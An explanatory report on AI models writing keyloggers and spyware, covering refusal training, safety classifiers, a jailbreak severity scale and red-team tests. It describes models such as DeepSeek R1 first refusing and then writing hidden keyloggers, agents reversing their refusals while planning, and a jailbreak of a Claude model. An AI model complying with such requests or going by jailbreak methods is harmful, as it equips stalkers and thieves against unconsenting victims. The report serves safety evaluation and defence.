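# Keylogger Generation by Language Models: Misuse Risk, Dual Use and Safety Evaluation

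## What keyloggers do and how language models handle requests for them

A keylogger is software or hardware that records the keys a person presses on a keyboard, which can include passwords, private messages and card numbers. Employers, parents, police and researchers use keyloggers for lawful monitoring, but thieves, spies and abusive partners also use them in secret. A simple keylogger takes little skill to write, and large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write keyloggers when they do not refuse. The companies that develop these models therefore have to decide which requests a model should refuse, which is difficult because a security teacher and a stalker may type the same request.

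Definitions of "keylogger" differ on whether bad intent is part of the meaning. The *Keylogger* entry from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, includes it, describing a malicious program or piece of hardware. The *key logger* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary covers only programs and mentions passwords and encryption keys as the target. A neutral definition is more useful for judging requests, because psychologists who study how people write also use keystroke recorders, with the writers' consent.

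A hardware keylogger is typically a small device that sits inside the keyboard or between the keyboard and the computer, and stores keystrokes in its own memory. It works as soon as the computer has power, so it can record even the password that unlocks an encrypted disk. Security software is unlikely to detect it, but someone who checks behind the desk may find it. A software keylogger runs on the computer or phone and reads the input as the person types. Encrypted web connections don't protect against it because it captures the text before the browser encrypts it.

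Hardware keyloggers are older than the personal computer. In the 1970s, Soviet spies planted bugs in IBM Selectric electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The bugs magnetically detected the movement of the parts that turned the print head, and transmitted the typed characters. Soviet embassies used manual typewriters for classified documents, apparently because such bugs could not work on them.

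### The five functions of keylogging software

What a language model can hand over directly is the software kind. Described purely by what it does, such software has up to five functions:

- It captures input. Keystrokes are the core, but many programs also copy the clipboard or take screenshots, which catches text that nobody typed.
- It stores what it has captured, often in a file on the device.
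- It sends the record elsewhere. Some loggers lack this function, and NIST, in its 2013 guide to handling malware, notes that the attacker then has to retrieve the data from the machine.
- It starts again after a reboot. Otherwise the recording would end the first time the user switched the device off.
- It stays hidden, so that the user does not find and remove it.

Trend Micro's *What is a Keylogger?* gives the last two as the aims of a keylogger once it is on a device. A separate program can also conceal the keylogger. NIST's guide describes a rootkit as a set of files that alters a system to hide its own presence, and in the guide's example of an attack, the intruder installs a rootkit and a keystroke logger together.

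A program that captures keystrokes and stores them is a recorder. It becomes spyware if it also sends the data elsewhere, restarts with the computer and hides itself, all without the user's knowledge. The user's knowledge is the most important of these conditions. NIST defines *spyware* as software that someone secretly installs on a system to gather information on people without their knowledge. A cloud backup program also starts with the computer and sends the user's files to a distant server, but it is not spyware, because the user chose it and can see it. Plenty of legitimate background software also runs without a window. Someone who reads only the code can often tell what a program collects and where the data goes, but not what the person at the keyboard has agreed to.

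NIST classes keystroke loggers as "attacker tools" and says that, strictly speaking, they are not malware, because they cannot infect a computer by themselves. MITRE's *CAPEC-568*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns run by a US non-profit, describes an attack in which the attacker picks a person, installs the keylogger, records for some time, works out which strings are probably passwords, and logs in with them. The only prerequisite it lists is the ability to install the program, in person or remotely. A model that writes a keylogger has therefore supplied one part of the attack. The other parts hinder some attackers more than others, since a stranger abroad needs to find a way into the device, while a partner who knows the phone's passcode already has one.

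### Stalkerware, infostealers and remote access trojans

Spyware, in the broad sense, is software that collects information from a device without its user's informed consent. Several kinds of spyware log keystrokes, either as their only function or as one feature among many.

Stalkerware is spyware that one private person uses to monitor another, often a partner. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Information for media* adds that the software must work without the consent of the device's user and without "explicit, persistent notification" to them. The Coalition, which includes security companies and groups that support abuse victims, does not treat having someone's phone or knowing their login as proof of consent. This matters because couples often share passcodes.

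A product's advertised purpose is weak evidence of how people will use it. In 2020 the security company F-Secure found that Cerberus, an app sold as protection against theft, made up 52 percent of its stalkerware detections across unique mobile devices. According to the Coalition's summary, the app could hide on an Android phone, prevent its own deletion, track the phone's location, take screenshots and record sound. Each of these functions would help a stalker as well as an owner trying to recover a stolen phone.

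An infostealer is malware that gathers passwords and other saved data and sends them to an attacker. The main difference from a keylogger is that an infostealer can steal all the logins saved in a browser at once, whereas a keylogger has to wait for the victim to type something valuable. A remote access trojan lets an attacker control an infected computer remotely, which commonly includes recording keystrokes.

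Criminals combine these tools and sell what they collect. In November 2026, police in nine countries and the European police agency Europol took down servers behind three malware operations, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). One operation ran the infostealer StealC, and another ran the remote access trojan CastleRAT. Police recovered more than 6 million credentials (usernames, passwords and similar proofs of identity). The suspects had been selling such logins to buyers who used them for further attacks, including ransomware. Police had found 27 million stolen credentials in an earlier round in June, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*. Microsoft had linked StealC and a second program, Amadey, to more than 140,000 infected computers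 in the first two weeks of May.

Private estimates are far higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* cites figures from the threat intelligence company Flashpoint of 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, up 27 percent on the previous six months, and 1.7 billion stolen credentials. That is about 230 credentials per device, which fits programs that copy all of a device's saved passwords better than programs that record typing. The police and Flashpoint figures are hard to compare because police count what they recover, while Flashpoint, which has a commercial interest in the subject, estimates the whole trade. Both sets of figures cover the market where a keylogger's output would go, so they don't show how much of it comes from keyloggers.

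The counts for stalkerware are smaller and probably much too low. *Casi la mitad de los adultos sufrió abuso digital*, in the Peruvian newspaper Diario Correo, reports that the security company Kaspersky found stalkerware affecting more than 34,000 users in 2024 and 2025 and 127,000 over five years. Kaspersky can detect only what its own products encounter, so the total omits victims whose phones have no security software or whose partners control the phone's settings.

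### How a model learns to write code and to refuse

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model, including public source code, manuals and programmers' forums, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Most of the model's ability to program begins at this stage, and later training on coding tasks improves it.

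Ordinary software performs the same basic operations as a keylogger. Games read the keyboard, text editors write to files, and chat programs send data over a network. A model that can write those programs can write most of the components of a keylogger, so a developer who deleted every known keylogger from its training text would not remove the ability.

The tendency to refuse comes from a later stage of training, called refusal training. The developer collects requests, some of them harmful, along with possible responses. People, or another model working from written rules, judge which responses are better, and the developer trains the model to make those more likely. The better response to a harmful request may be to decline or to offer safe, related help, such as checking a laptop for spyware.

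Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain kinds of request, rather than a list of forbidden programs. The model generalises from the training examples and can do so badly. It may refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, or comply with a harmful request that resembles nothing in the training. The ability to write the code remains in the model's parameters throughout. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

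In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) distinguish code requests, which ask for software that would carry out a harmful act when run, from knowledge requests, which ask for an explanation that a person would still have to put into practice. A model that fails to refuse a code request may return a keylogger that runs as written. Young and Moody conclude that coding models should refuse more strictly than general chat assistants.

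Their argument holds for the single act of compliance, though a working keylogger still has to reach a victim's device. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), an earlier release of the same collection of requests, calls it plausible that the two kinds of request trigger distinct refusal pathways inside a model, but leaves the test to later work.

### What a safety classifier adds

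Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse dangerous requests but doesn't guarantee it, so developers often add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier can still block a request or output when a prompt gets the main model to comply. A classifier that reads outputs can also catch keyloggers requested in vague terms, because code that records keystrokes, sends them elsewhere and hides itself is recognisable regardless of how the request was worded. Developers can also retrain a classifier without changing the main model. But the classifier works from much the same text as the model, so it is no better able to determine who will install the program or on whose computer.

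Filters of this sort can also block harmless research. Young and Moody used five models to label 6,675 requests from existing safety tests as requests for code or for knowledge. Some of the requests were for malicious code, but the models only had to label them, not write the software. Young and Moody accessed one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, through an outside hosting provider, which refused 123 of the requests (1.84 percent) under its content policy.

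### When the model can run its own code

When a chat assistant writes a program, the user still has to save, run and debug it. A coding agent is a model that can write files, run programs and act on the results. If the first version crashes, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. A user without the skill to fix a broken program may therefore end up with a working one.

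Agents also give safeguards more to cover. An agent may build a program over dozens of small steps, few of which look harmful on their own, so a check on the first request can miss what the finished program does. If the agent has access to a real machine, it can cause damage during the session, before anyone copies the code elsewhere.

Tests of agents have to check what the agents do as well as what they say. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review, describes RedCode, a test that includes 4,050 cases of risky code in two programming languages. The testers put 19 models into three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and let them execute code in containers, which are closed-off environments on a real system. Scripts then checked the results. The agents were more likely to reject risky operations on the operating system than code with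 technical flaws. They were also less likely to reject a task in natural language than the same kind of task presented as code. This second result would be expected if refusal is a learned habit that depends on the form of a request as well as its consequences.

### Why safeguards stay behind when the weights leave

All of this assumes that users reach the model through the developer or a host it works with. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever runs it can weaken or remove its tendency to refuse by training it further. The classifier is separate from the parameters, so the model runs without one unless the new operator installs it. The developer also has no account to suspend and no record of what users ask. The filter that stopped 123 of Young and Moody's requests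 belonged to the hosting provider, so it would not have applied to someone running gpt-oss-120b on their own hardware.

*MalGEN* (2025) is a testbed that generates malware behaviour under controlled conditions so that others can evaluate it. The researchers ran eight small open-weight coding models on their own machines. They left out closed models, which are available only on their developers' terms, because those models often restrict responses to potentially malicious instructions.

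According to Flashpoint findings reported by Infosecurity Magazine, many attackers now run open-source AI locally instead of paying for underground services. Over six months, the company also collected more than 22 million posts about malicious uses of AI from illicit forums and closed chat channels, but that count doesn't show how many of the people posting had a working program.

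## Why generating spyware is treated as high-risk

Someone who wants to spy on another person with spyware has to obtain the code, make it work, get it onto the victim's device, keep the victim from noticing it, collect what it records, such as passwords, and exploit that information. The danger of a model writing spyware depends on how many of these steps its answer completes and whether the remaining steps would stop the person who asked.

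### From the request to the harm

A remote criminal and an abusive partner face very different versions of the same six steps.

| Step | What a model's answer can supply | What a remote criminal still has to do | What an abusive partner still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the code | The program | Nothing | Nothing |
| Make it work | Corrections, or a tested program if the model can run code | Guess what kind of device the victim has | Try it on the device itself |
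| Get it onto the device | The wording of a deceptive message | Trick the victim or break in | Unlock the device |
| Keep it unnoticed | Functions meant to hide the program | Get past security software on a machine they can't see | Get past the same software, and a victim who may look |
| Collect the data | A function that sends the record elsewhere | Run a server that police may trace | Pick up the device again |
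| Exploit it | Help with sorting the record | Use or sell the logins before they expire | Read it |

When a model fulfills a request for spyware code, it supplies the program and, if it is a coding agent, much of the debugging. The code may include functions for hiding the program and sending data, but the attacker can find out whether they work only by trying them on a real target. For a remote criminal, the hardest step is usually delivery, which requires persuading the victim to run the program or finding a flaw that lets the attacker in. A model can help with delivery too, but that takes a separate request, which the developer has a separate chance to refuse.

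In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a list of what the safety classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block. The list has separate entries for writing malware, delivering it, evading security software, running the servers that control infected machines, and moving stolen data off the owner's devices. An attacker who gets one answer past the classifiers therefore faces them again at the next step if they keep using the same model, and Anthropic seems to have planned for this.

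Attackers most often use models for the early steps of an attack. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), 560 of them (67.3 percent) had used AI to prepare, for instance by writing malware, while 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. But the balance was shifting. Over the period, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose 8.9 percent, while AI-assisted phishing (sending deceptive messages to get into a system) fell 8.6 percent.

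Data of this kind probably includes few abusive partners. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and it mapped them onto MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques. Somebody who asks once for a program to put on a spouse's laptop leaves very little to map. Yet this person needs fewer steps than anyone else to cause harm, and may lack only the program. They can install it while the owner is asleep, and they don't need a buyer for the data because they want to read it themselves.

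An employer who owns the laptops has even easier access, because the IT department can install software on every company machine at once. Some of that monitoring is lawful, and a large employer can buy a finished product for it. A small business owner who wants to read one employee's messages in secret is more like the abusive partner, in motive and in what they would want from a model.

A request for a basic keylogger, with no means of delivery and no way to evade security software, looks the least like professional crime, but that keylogger may be all someone needs to spy on a partner. A classifier that checked only for signs of a sophisticated attack would miss the request.

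### What if keyloggers are already freely available?

An obvious objection to refusing to write keyloggers is that they are easy to get. Programmers publish simple ones as exercises, companies sell monitoring apps, and criminals sell infostealers. On this view, a model that writes a keylogger provides little uplift, meaning that it lets a person do little they couldn't already do with the tools and information they have. Some of the usual arguments for strictness answer this objection better than others.

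Young and Moody argue for stricter coding models on grounds of severity, because a model that complies returns "a working weapon" and not just text. This argument compares code with prose, but the objection is that similar code can already be downloaded. Downloaded code also works, often better than a model's first draft, which considerably weakens their argument. Young and Moody also did not measure harm. Their labelling exercise showed only that models can distinguish requests for code from requests for knowledge fairly consistently.

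Their distinction is still useful for deciding what to refuse first. If a developer is going to refuse some keylogger requests, requests for the program are better candidates than requests for an explanation, because refusing only the code still allows open discussion of how attacks happen. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, by the same two researchers, warns that education, research and defensive work all depend on that discussion, and that refusing both kinds of request would undermine them.

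A second argument is that models let unskilled people do what once took training. IT-Online reports that in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes this small difference to AI's ability to perform highly technical tasks for the actor. That is plausible, but everyone in the study was using AI, so the figures can't show how many techniques the least skilled would have managed without it.

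The argument that language models give spyware to people who lack the skill to write it is weak for a plain keylogger, because somebody who can't program could always buy an app. It is stronger for the work around the keylogger, such as adapting it to an unusual device or finding out why it keeps crashing, because a free download doesn't come with anyone to ask.

The objection that keyloggers are already freely available is weakest against the argument that models make new variants easy to produce. Security software recognises much malware by comparing files with samples that analysts have already collected. Security companies can download a publicly available keylogger and update their products to detect it. A model can write a program that does the same job with different code, and the comparison may then find no match.

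The advantage has limits. Criminals could disguise known malware long before language models existed, and Anthropic lists requests for such disguises as a separate prohibited use. Many security products also monitor what a program does while it runs, so they can detect one that records keystrokes and sends them to a stranger, whoever wrote it. Easily produced variants probably matter more to a criminal who attacks thousands of people and needs the program to stay undetected for weeks than to someone monitoring one phone with no security software.

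The last argument is that the harm falls on someone other than the person asking. An adult who asks a model for advice on a dangerous sport is mostly risking their own safety. The person whose typing a keylogger records never agreed to it and, if the program works, never finds out. The availability objection is that the victim would have been no safer if the model had refused. That may be true when the person asking is a determined stalker, who will buy an app instead, but it is less clearly true of someone who asks in a jealous moment and would drop the idea if the model refused. No one knows how many such people there are.

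Availability also reduces the harm that refusals do to legitimate users. If anyone can download a keylogger, so can a psychologist who records volunteers' typing or a security tester with a signed contract, and they lose only a few minutes when a model refuses. Refusals do more harm if these users need something custom-made, or if the model starts to refuse harmless programs that read the keyboard. For a plain keylogger, though, free availability reduces both the good and the harm that a refusal does, so the objection shows that the decision matters less than it first appears, but not that developers should comply.

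### Two meanings of "high-risk"

Calling spyware generation high-risk can mean that spyware belongs to a category of content a developer has decided not to produce, or that the ability to produce it could lead to large-scale harm. People often confuse these two meanings, which lead to different conclusions about keyloggers.

Anthropic's list for Fable 5 uses the first meaning. Its "prohibited use" category covers developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware, including stealers, spyware and stalkerware. Anthropic does not name keyloggers, so it is unclear whether the category covers a visible recorder that runs with the user's consent. Anthropic says it prohibits the activities in this category because they offer far more to attackers than to defenders. It adds that each is of little direct use to defenders, plainly criminal, or capable of very serious harm.

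Anthropic puts spyware in a stricter category than the one it calls "high-risk dual use", which covers activities that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. One example is penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to try to break into its systems. Whether such work is harmful depends on who is doing it and with what permission. In July Anthropic planned to block these requests until it could limit access to people it had checked. By October it had loosened restrictions for approved security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

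The second meaning comes from the frameworks that AI companies use to manage high-severity or extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, describes how companies set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a system could otherwise enable serious harm. The Forum admits that the thresholds are hard to set, because an advanced capability today may be commonplace defensive practice in a few years.

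Automated discovery of software flaws is a clear example of a capability with that kind of reach. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes an assessment in which Mythos, another Anthropic model, reportedly combined four vulnerabilities to defeat a web browser's security. The sequence included escaping the sandbox, where the browser isolates untrusted code. Anthropic says this would have taken security experts weeks. IAPS warns that if attackers and defenders can both automate such work, people may discover flaws faster than anyone can repair them, which would put many systems at risk at once.

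A basic keylogger has far less reach than that, since it records only what is typed on one device. Operations that steal millions of logins can do so because they infect many machines and have buyers for the data. The recording code is probably the easiest part for them to replace. A basic keylogger is therefore high-risk only in the first meaning, as a type of content. It would start to be high-risk in the second if a model could also spread it to thousands of devices without help.

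### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published its list with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which focuses on capability. The scale followed a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". CNAS describes its exact severity as contested, and there was then no agreed way to measure it.

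The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The score is highest when the output matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts and the consequences of misuse would be severe. It falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few outputs that work.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks that the same technique unlocks. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
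- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it. The skill in question is skill with language models, whereas capability gain is about skill in hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

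Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into one of Anthropic's severity levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

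Anthropic illustrates the gate with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a capability nobody else had, and the jailbreak would get a higher rating. If a jailbreak led a model to the same finding today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the flaw, and the level would drop to CJS-0.

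*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports other examples from the two ends of the scale. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials. SQL injection means slipping database commands into a website's input fields.

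*New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a similar system that the Frontier Model Forum has since drafted for the whole industry. It also has four components, each scored from zero to three, and capability gain is again the most important. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. One example in the draft is a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak gives them no advantage unless the model's version is better.

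### Scoring a basic keylogger

Anthropic's scale rates jailbreaks, not programs, so the score below is for a jailbreak that gets a model to write a basic keylogger and does nothing else. The score is inferred from Anthropic's definitions and is not a rating Anthropic has issued.

If a jailbreak produces a keylogger that saves keystrokes to a file but has no means of delivery and cannot evade security software, the capability gain is zero because free programs do the same. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is widely shared on social media and works every time. The closest published example, the tutorial-level SQL injection, gets the same rating for much the same reason.

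The score of zero is open to dispute. According to Mitchell, the framework also counts techniques that materially reduce the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. A coding agent that writes, tests and repairs a keylogger for someone who can't program might do that. Anthropic gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices, so the gain would be small. But the other axes count once the score is above zero. A public jailbreak that needs no skill would score high on ease and discoverability, and it might end up some way above the bottom of the scale. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether a reviewer thinks a beginner has gained nothing or only a little.

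A keylogger is also poor evidence of how serious a jailbreak is, because it shows only that the safeguards failed once. A jailbreak that also produces ransomware and exploits for unknown vulnerabilities belongs near the top of the severity scale, even if the researcher tried a keylogger first.

### Are the ban and the low score consistent?

Anthropic prohibits spyware outright, yet its severity scale would probably give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that produces basic spyware. The two differ because the list of prohibited uses is for deciding which requests to block, while the scale is for describing how much an attacker gains when a block fails. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum states in its own draft that a rating of zero does not mean that a jailbreak is harmless or that a company should ignore it, only that the platform's normal policies and standard cybersecurity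 ratings are enough to deal with it.

It is harder to explain why availability should determine the score but have no effect on the ban. Anthropic prohibits stalkerware even though it is widely available, yet it does consider availability when it decides which vulnerability searches to block. It blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but classes the search for flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. It reasons that if many models can find a flaw, letting Fable 5 find and fix it is beneficial.

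An honest user who finds a known flaw in their own software can repair it, but it is hard to think of a defender who needs new stalkerware. When allowing a request does almost no good, even a small risk of harm is enough reason to refuse it, and it matters little that the same thing is sold elsewhere. Anthropic's two positions are therefore consistent in the case of stalkerware.

The reasons for treating spyware as high-risk apply less well to keyloggers in general. Keyloggers are useful to researchers who record consenting volunteers and to security teams testing whether their defences would detect one. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as techniques for evading detection. It keeps the prohibition because the potential for harm is so high and these techniques appear so often in real attacks, though it says it may add or remove items later.

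None of the scale's axes measures who the victim is or how close the attacker is to them. A man who puts a copied keylogger on his wife's laptop may learn where she plans to go when she leaves him, but the scale compares cyberattack capabilities and he has gained no new one, so his case ranks at the bottom. The part of Anthropic's approach that covers this case is the ban on stalkerware.

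## What models have produced in tests and in real attacks

Refusing a request for a keylogger prevents harm only if the model could have written a working one. Refusal rates do not measure that ability, and according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, rates from different sets of prompts are not comparable. Fewer tests examine the code itself. Some researchers only check it for syntax errors, others run it, and a few submit it to antivirus scanners. Nobody installs it on an unsuspecting person's computer, so these tests do not measure actual harm.

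### Two keyloggers written to order

HYAS Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave an early demonstration in March 2023. According to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), HYAS built a program called BlackMamba that used a language model to write a new keylogging function each time it ran. HYAS tested it against one endpoint detection and response product, which is security software that monitors what programs do on a device, and the product often raised no alert.

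HYAS's claim that such malware is "virtually undetectable" goes well beyond its evidence. The company ran its own test against a single unnamed product from a competitor or partner, and the only frequency Dark Reading gives is "often". The demonstration does show that a model available in early 2023 could write a working keylogging function on request.

Tenable's *DeepSeek Deep Dive* shows more clearly where generated code fails. In March 2025 the security company asked DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, for a Windows keylogger that would hide itself and its keystroke log. R1 refused at first but later complied. Its program had four errors serious enough to stop it working, and R1 could not fix any of them when asked, so the testers corrected the code by hand. The keylogger then compiled and ran, but it recorded every key twice and still appeared in the list of running programs.

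The testers then asked R1 for improvements. Its next version hid and encrypted the keystroke log, and the testers had to fix only one critical error. Hiding the running program was much harder, and that code worked only after a lot of manual correction. R1 also wrote several simple ransomware samples, but the testers had to edit all of them before they would compile.

Tenable concluded that R1 gives someone new to malware a useful collection of techniques and search terms. But the people who repaired the keylogger were professionals. A jealous partner with no programming experience would have been left with a broken program and a model that couldn't identify the fault. Tenable tested one model in a handful of conversations and did not count how often it succeeded, so its report is best read as a detailed example.

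### How often the programs run

Larger tests replace the human expert with a coding agent, which can run its own code and try again. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models inside OpenHands, an open-source agent. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three settings. In the first, the agent starts with an empty folder and one of 182 requests for malicious software. In the second, it has to complete one of 100 partly written malicious files. In the third, it has to fill in a missing function in one of 180 multi-file malicious projects.

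Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the agent had complied with each request and whether the output could cause harm. Software then checked potentially harmful code for syntax errors, and a second agent tried to run it in an isolated container. The researchers labelled 100 outputs themselves and disagreed with Claude on three. They also checked 50 verdicts on whether a program ran and found no mistakes.

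| Starting point | Agent complied | Output judged harmful | Harmful and free of syntax errors | Harmful and ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One incomplete malicious file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Malicious project with one function missing | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

All the percentages are shares of requests, averaged across models. A little over a quarter of requests that started from an empty folder ended in a harmful program that ran. Models differed widely, with DeepSeek R1 at 41.5 percent and OpenAI's o1 at 10.3 percent.

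The 4.3 percent score for single files has little to do with safety. The agent failed at least once to insert its code in the right place in about half of those runs, and never succeeded in about 11 percent. An agent better at editing files would probably score much higher even if it refused just as often.

The 31.3 percent figure for whole projects, by contrast, overstates the agent's uplift, because a user who already has a malicious project with one function missing has most of the malware. The origin of the projects may be more worrying. Saha and colleagues had a modified open-weight model with 24 billion parameters and little or no safety training write 182 of them, and kept 180 after static analysis, a scan by an outside service and a manual check.

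Agents did better on spyware than on most categories. They produced harmful output for 69.2 percent of spyware requests, and harmful programs that ran for 43.6 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the harmful spyware therefore ran, compared with about two-fifths of the rootkits. The gap makes sense because a rootkit has to alter the operating system, while spyware mostly does what ordinary programs do.

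But "ran" here means only that the program started, finished and reported no error. That criterion suits keyloggers badly, because a keylogger is supposed to keep running until somebody stops it, and a container usually has nobody typing in it. Saha and colleagues also restricted the agents' network access. A program could pass without capturing a keystroke or sending one anywhere.

The same models were more dangerous inside an agent than on their own. For openly malicious requests, the agent raised the share of harmful outputs by a factor of 1.6 on average. In the logs, models refused at first and then reversed the decision while planning the work. GPT-4.1 was the one exception, partly because it kept responding with requests for clarification, which the automated test could not answer. As a simple defence, the researchers also tried instructing the agent to assess both the request and the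 existing files before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models tested and barely changed in the fifth, Qwen3-235B.

Much smaller models can also produce programs, especially when the software around them splits the work into stages. The eight open-weight models in *MalGEN* have between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. The researchers wrote 120 descriptions of attacker behaviour and had each model attempt every one for both Windows and Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. When a single model did the whole task, 30.3 percent of attempts produced an executable program. When the testbed divided the work into planning, coding, assembly and packaging, the share rose to 50.9 percent, or 977 programs. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reached 81.3 percent.

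Of the 943 failures, 248 came from syntax or build errors, 196 from missing or mismatched software libraries, and 171 from separately written pieces of code that did not fit together. Most of the rest failed at packaging or for several reasons at once. A competent programmer or a stronger model could repair many of these. *MalGEN* had no repair stage, which its researchers list as a limitation.

They then ran the 977 programs in an isolated environment and used an automated tool to classify what each one did. The tool detected input capture, the core of a keylogger, in 30.0 percent. Some of these programs may not have been usable keyloggers, because the tool infers capabilities from a trace of each program's requests to the operating system, and nobody reports checking whether the programs produced a readable record of typing. The environment had no network connection, which is probably why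 functions for sending data elsewhere were less common.

### What an antivirus verdict can prove

Two of these research groups submitted generated malware to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Both found low detection rates but drew nearly opposite conclusions from them.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes the tests of risky code execution described earlier and a part called RedCode-Gen, which has 160 prompts covering eight categories of malware, none of which is labelled spyware. The researchers tested nine models, first alone and then as agents that could revise their code. To assess the code's quality, they used GPT-4 to judge whether it did everything the prompt specified and VirusTotal to check whether any vendor flagged it.

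As an agent, GPT-4 met the specification in 66.9 percent of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 79.4 percent, while Claude Opus refused 96.9 percent of the requests. The VirusTotal scores were far lower, ranging from 0 to 5.6 percent. The highest score, GPT-4's, corresponds to 9 programs out of 160. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign of a large gap between malware written by models and by people.

In *MalGEN*, none of the more than 75 engines in a scanning service flagged 45.7 percent of the programs, and most programs were flagged by five or fewer. The researchers interpreted this as a weakness in the scanners, arguing that the programs were malicious but built in ways the scanners had not encountered.

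A missed detection can't settle which of these is right, because harmless code and unfamiliar malware both get a clean result. Independent evidence of what the programs do would settle it, and *MalGEN* provides some. Its researchers trained seven ordinary classifiers to recognise malware by its behaviour. The classifiers reached 65 to 78 percent accuracy on the generated programs, compared with 85 to 94 percent on conventional samples, which suggests that many of the programs did behave like malware. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also built harmless programs with the same packaging tool for comparison, since packaging leaves traces that a classifier might pick up.

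The *RedCode* result is also two years old and comes from models that developers have since replaced. Guo and colleagues reported that models with better general coding ability wrote better malware, with a correlation of 0.448. The direction is expected, but with only nine models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

### From running to doing the job

Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025) reports one of the few tests that checked whether generated programs gave the right answer, as well as whether they ran without errors. The security company had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 write scripts to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Malware authors want to detect virtual machines because analysts often use them to study malware. The scripts were not keyloggers, but they are a reasonable test of whether generated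 code works on an unfamiliar computer.

A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the correct answer. On a common type of virtual machine, 10 of GPT-4's 20 scripts passed, as did 12 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. On a virtual desktop hosted by Amazon, only 3 of GPT-4's scripts and 2 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's passed. On a physical computer, 18 of each model's 20 scripts passed, but that result means little because a script that always answered "physical" would also have passed.

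Netskope concluded that the code was too unreliable for attackers to depend on. But both models dated from 2023, and in a preliminary test in the same report, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 tests on the Amazon desktop, where GPT-4 had passed 3. GPT-5 was also harder to misuse. When testers asked it for a different malicious script, it didn't refuse, but it wrote a safer program that did not do what they wanted. Netskope says the obstacle for attackers is shifting from code quality to safeguards.

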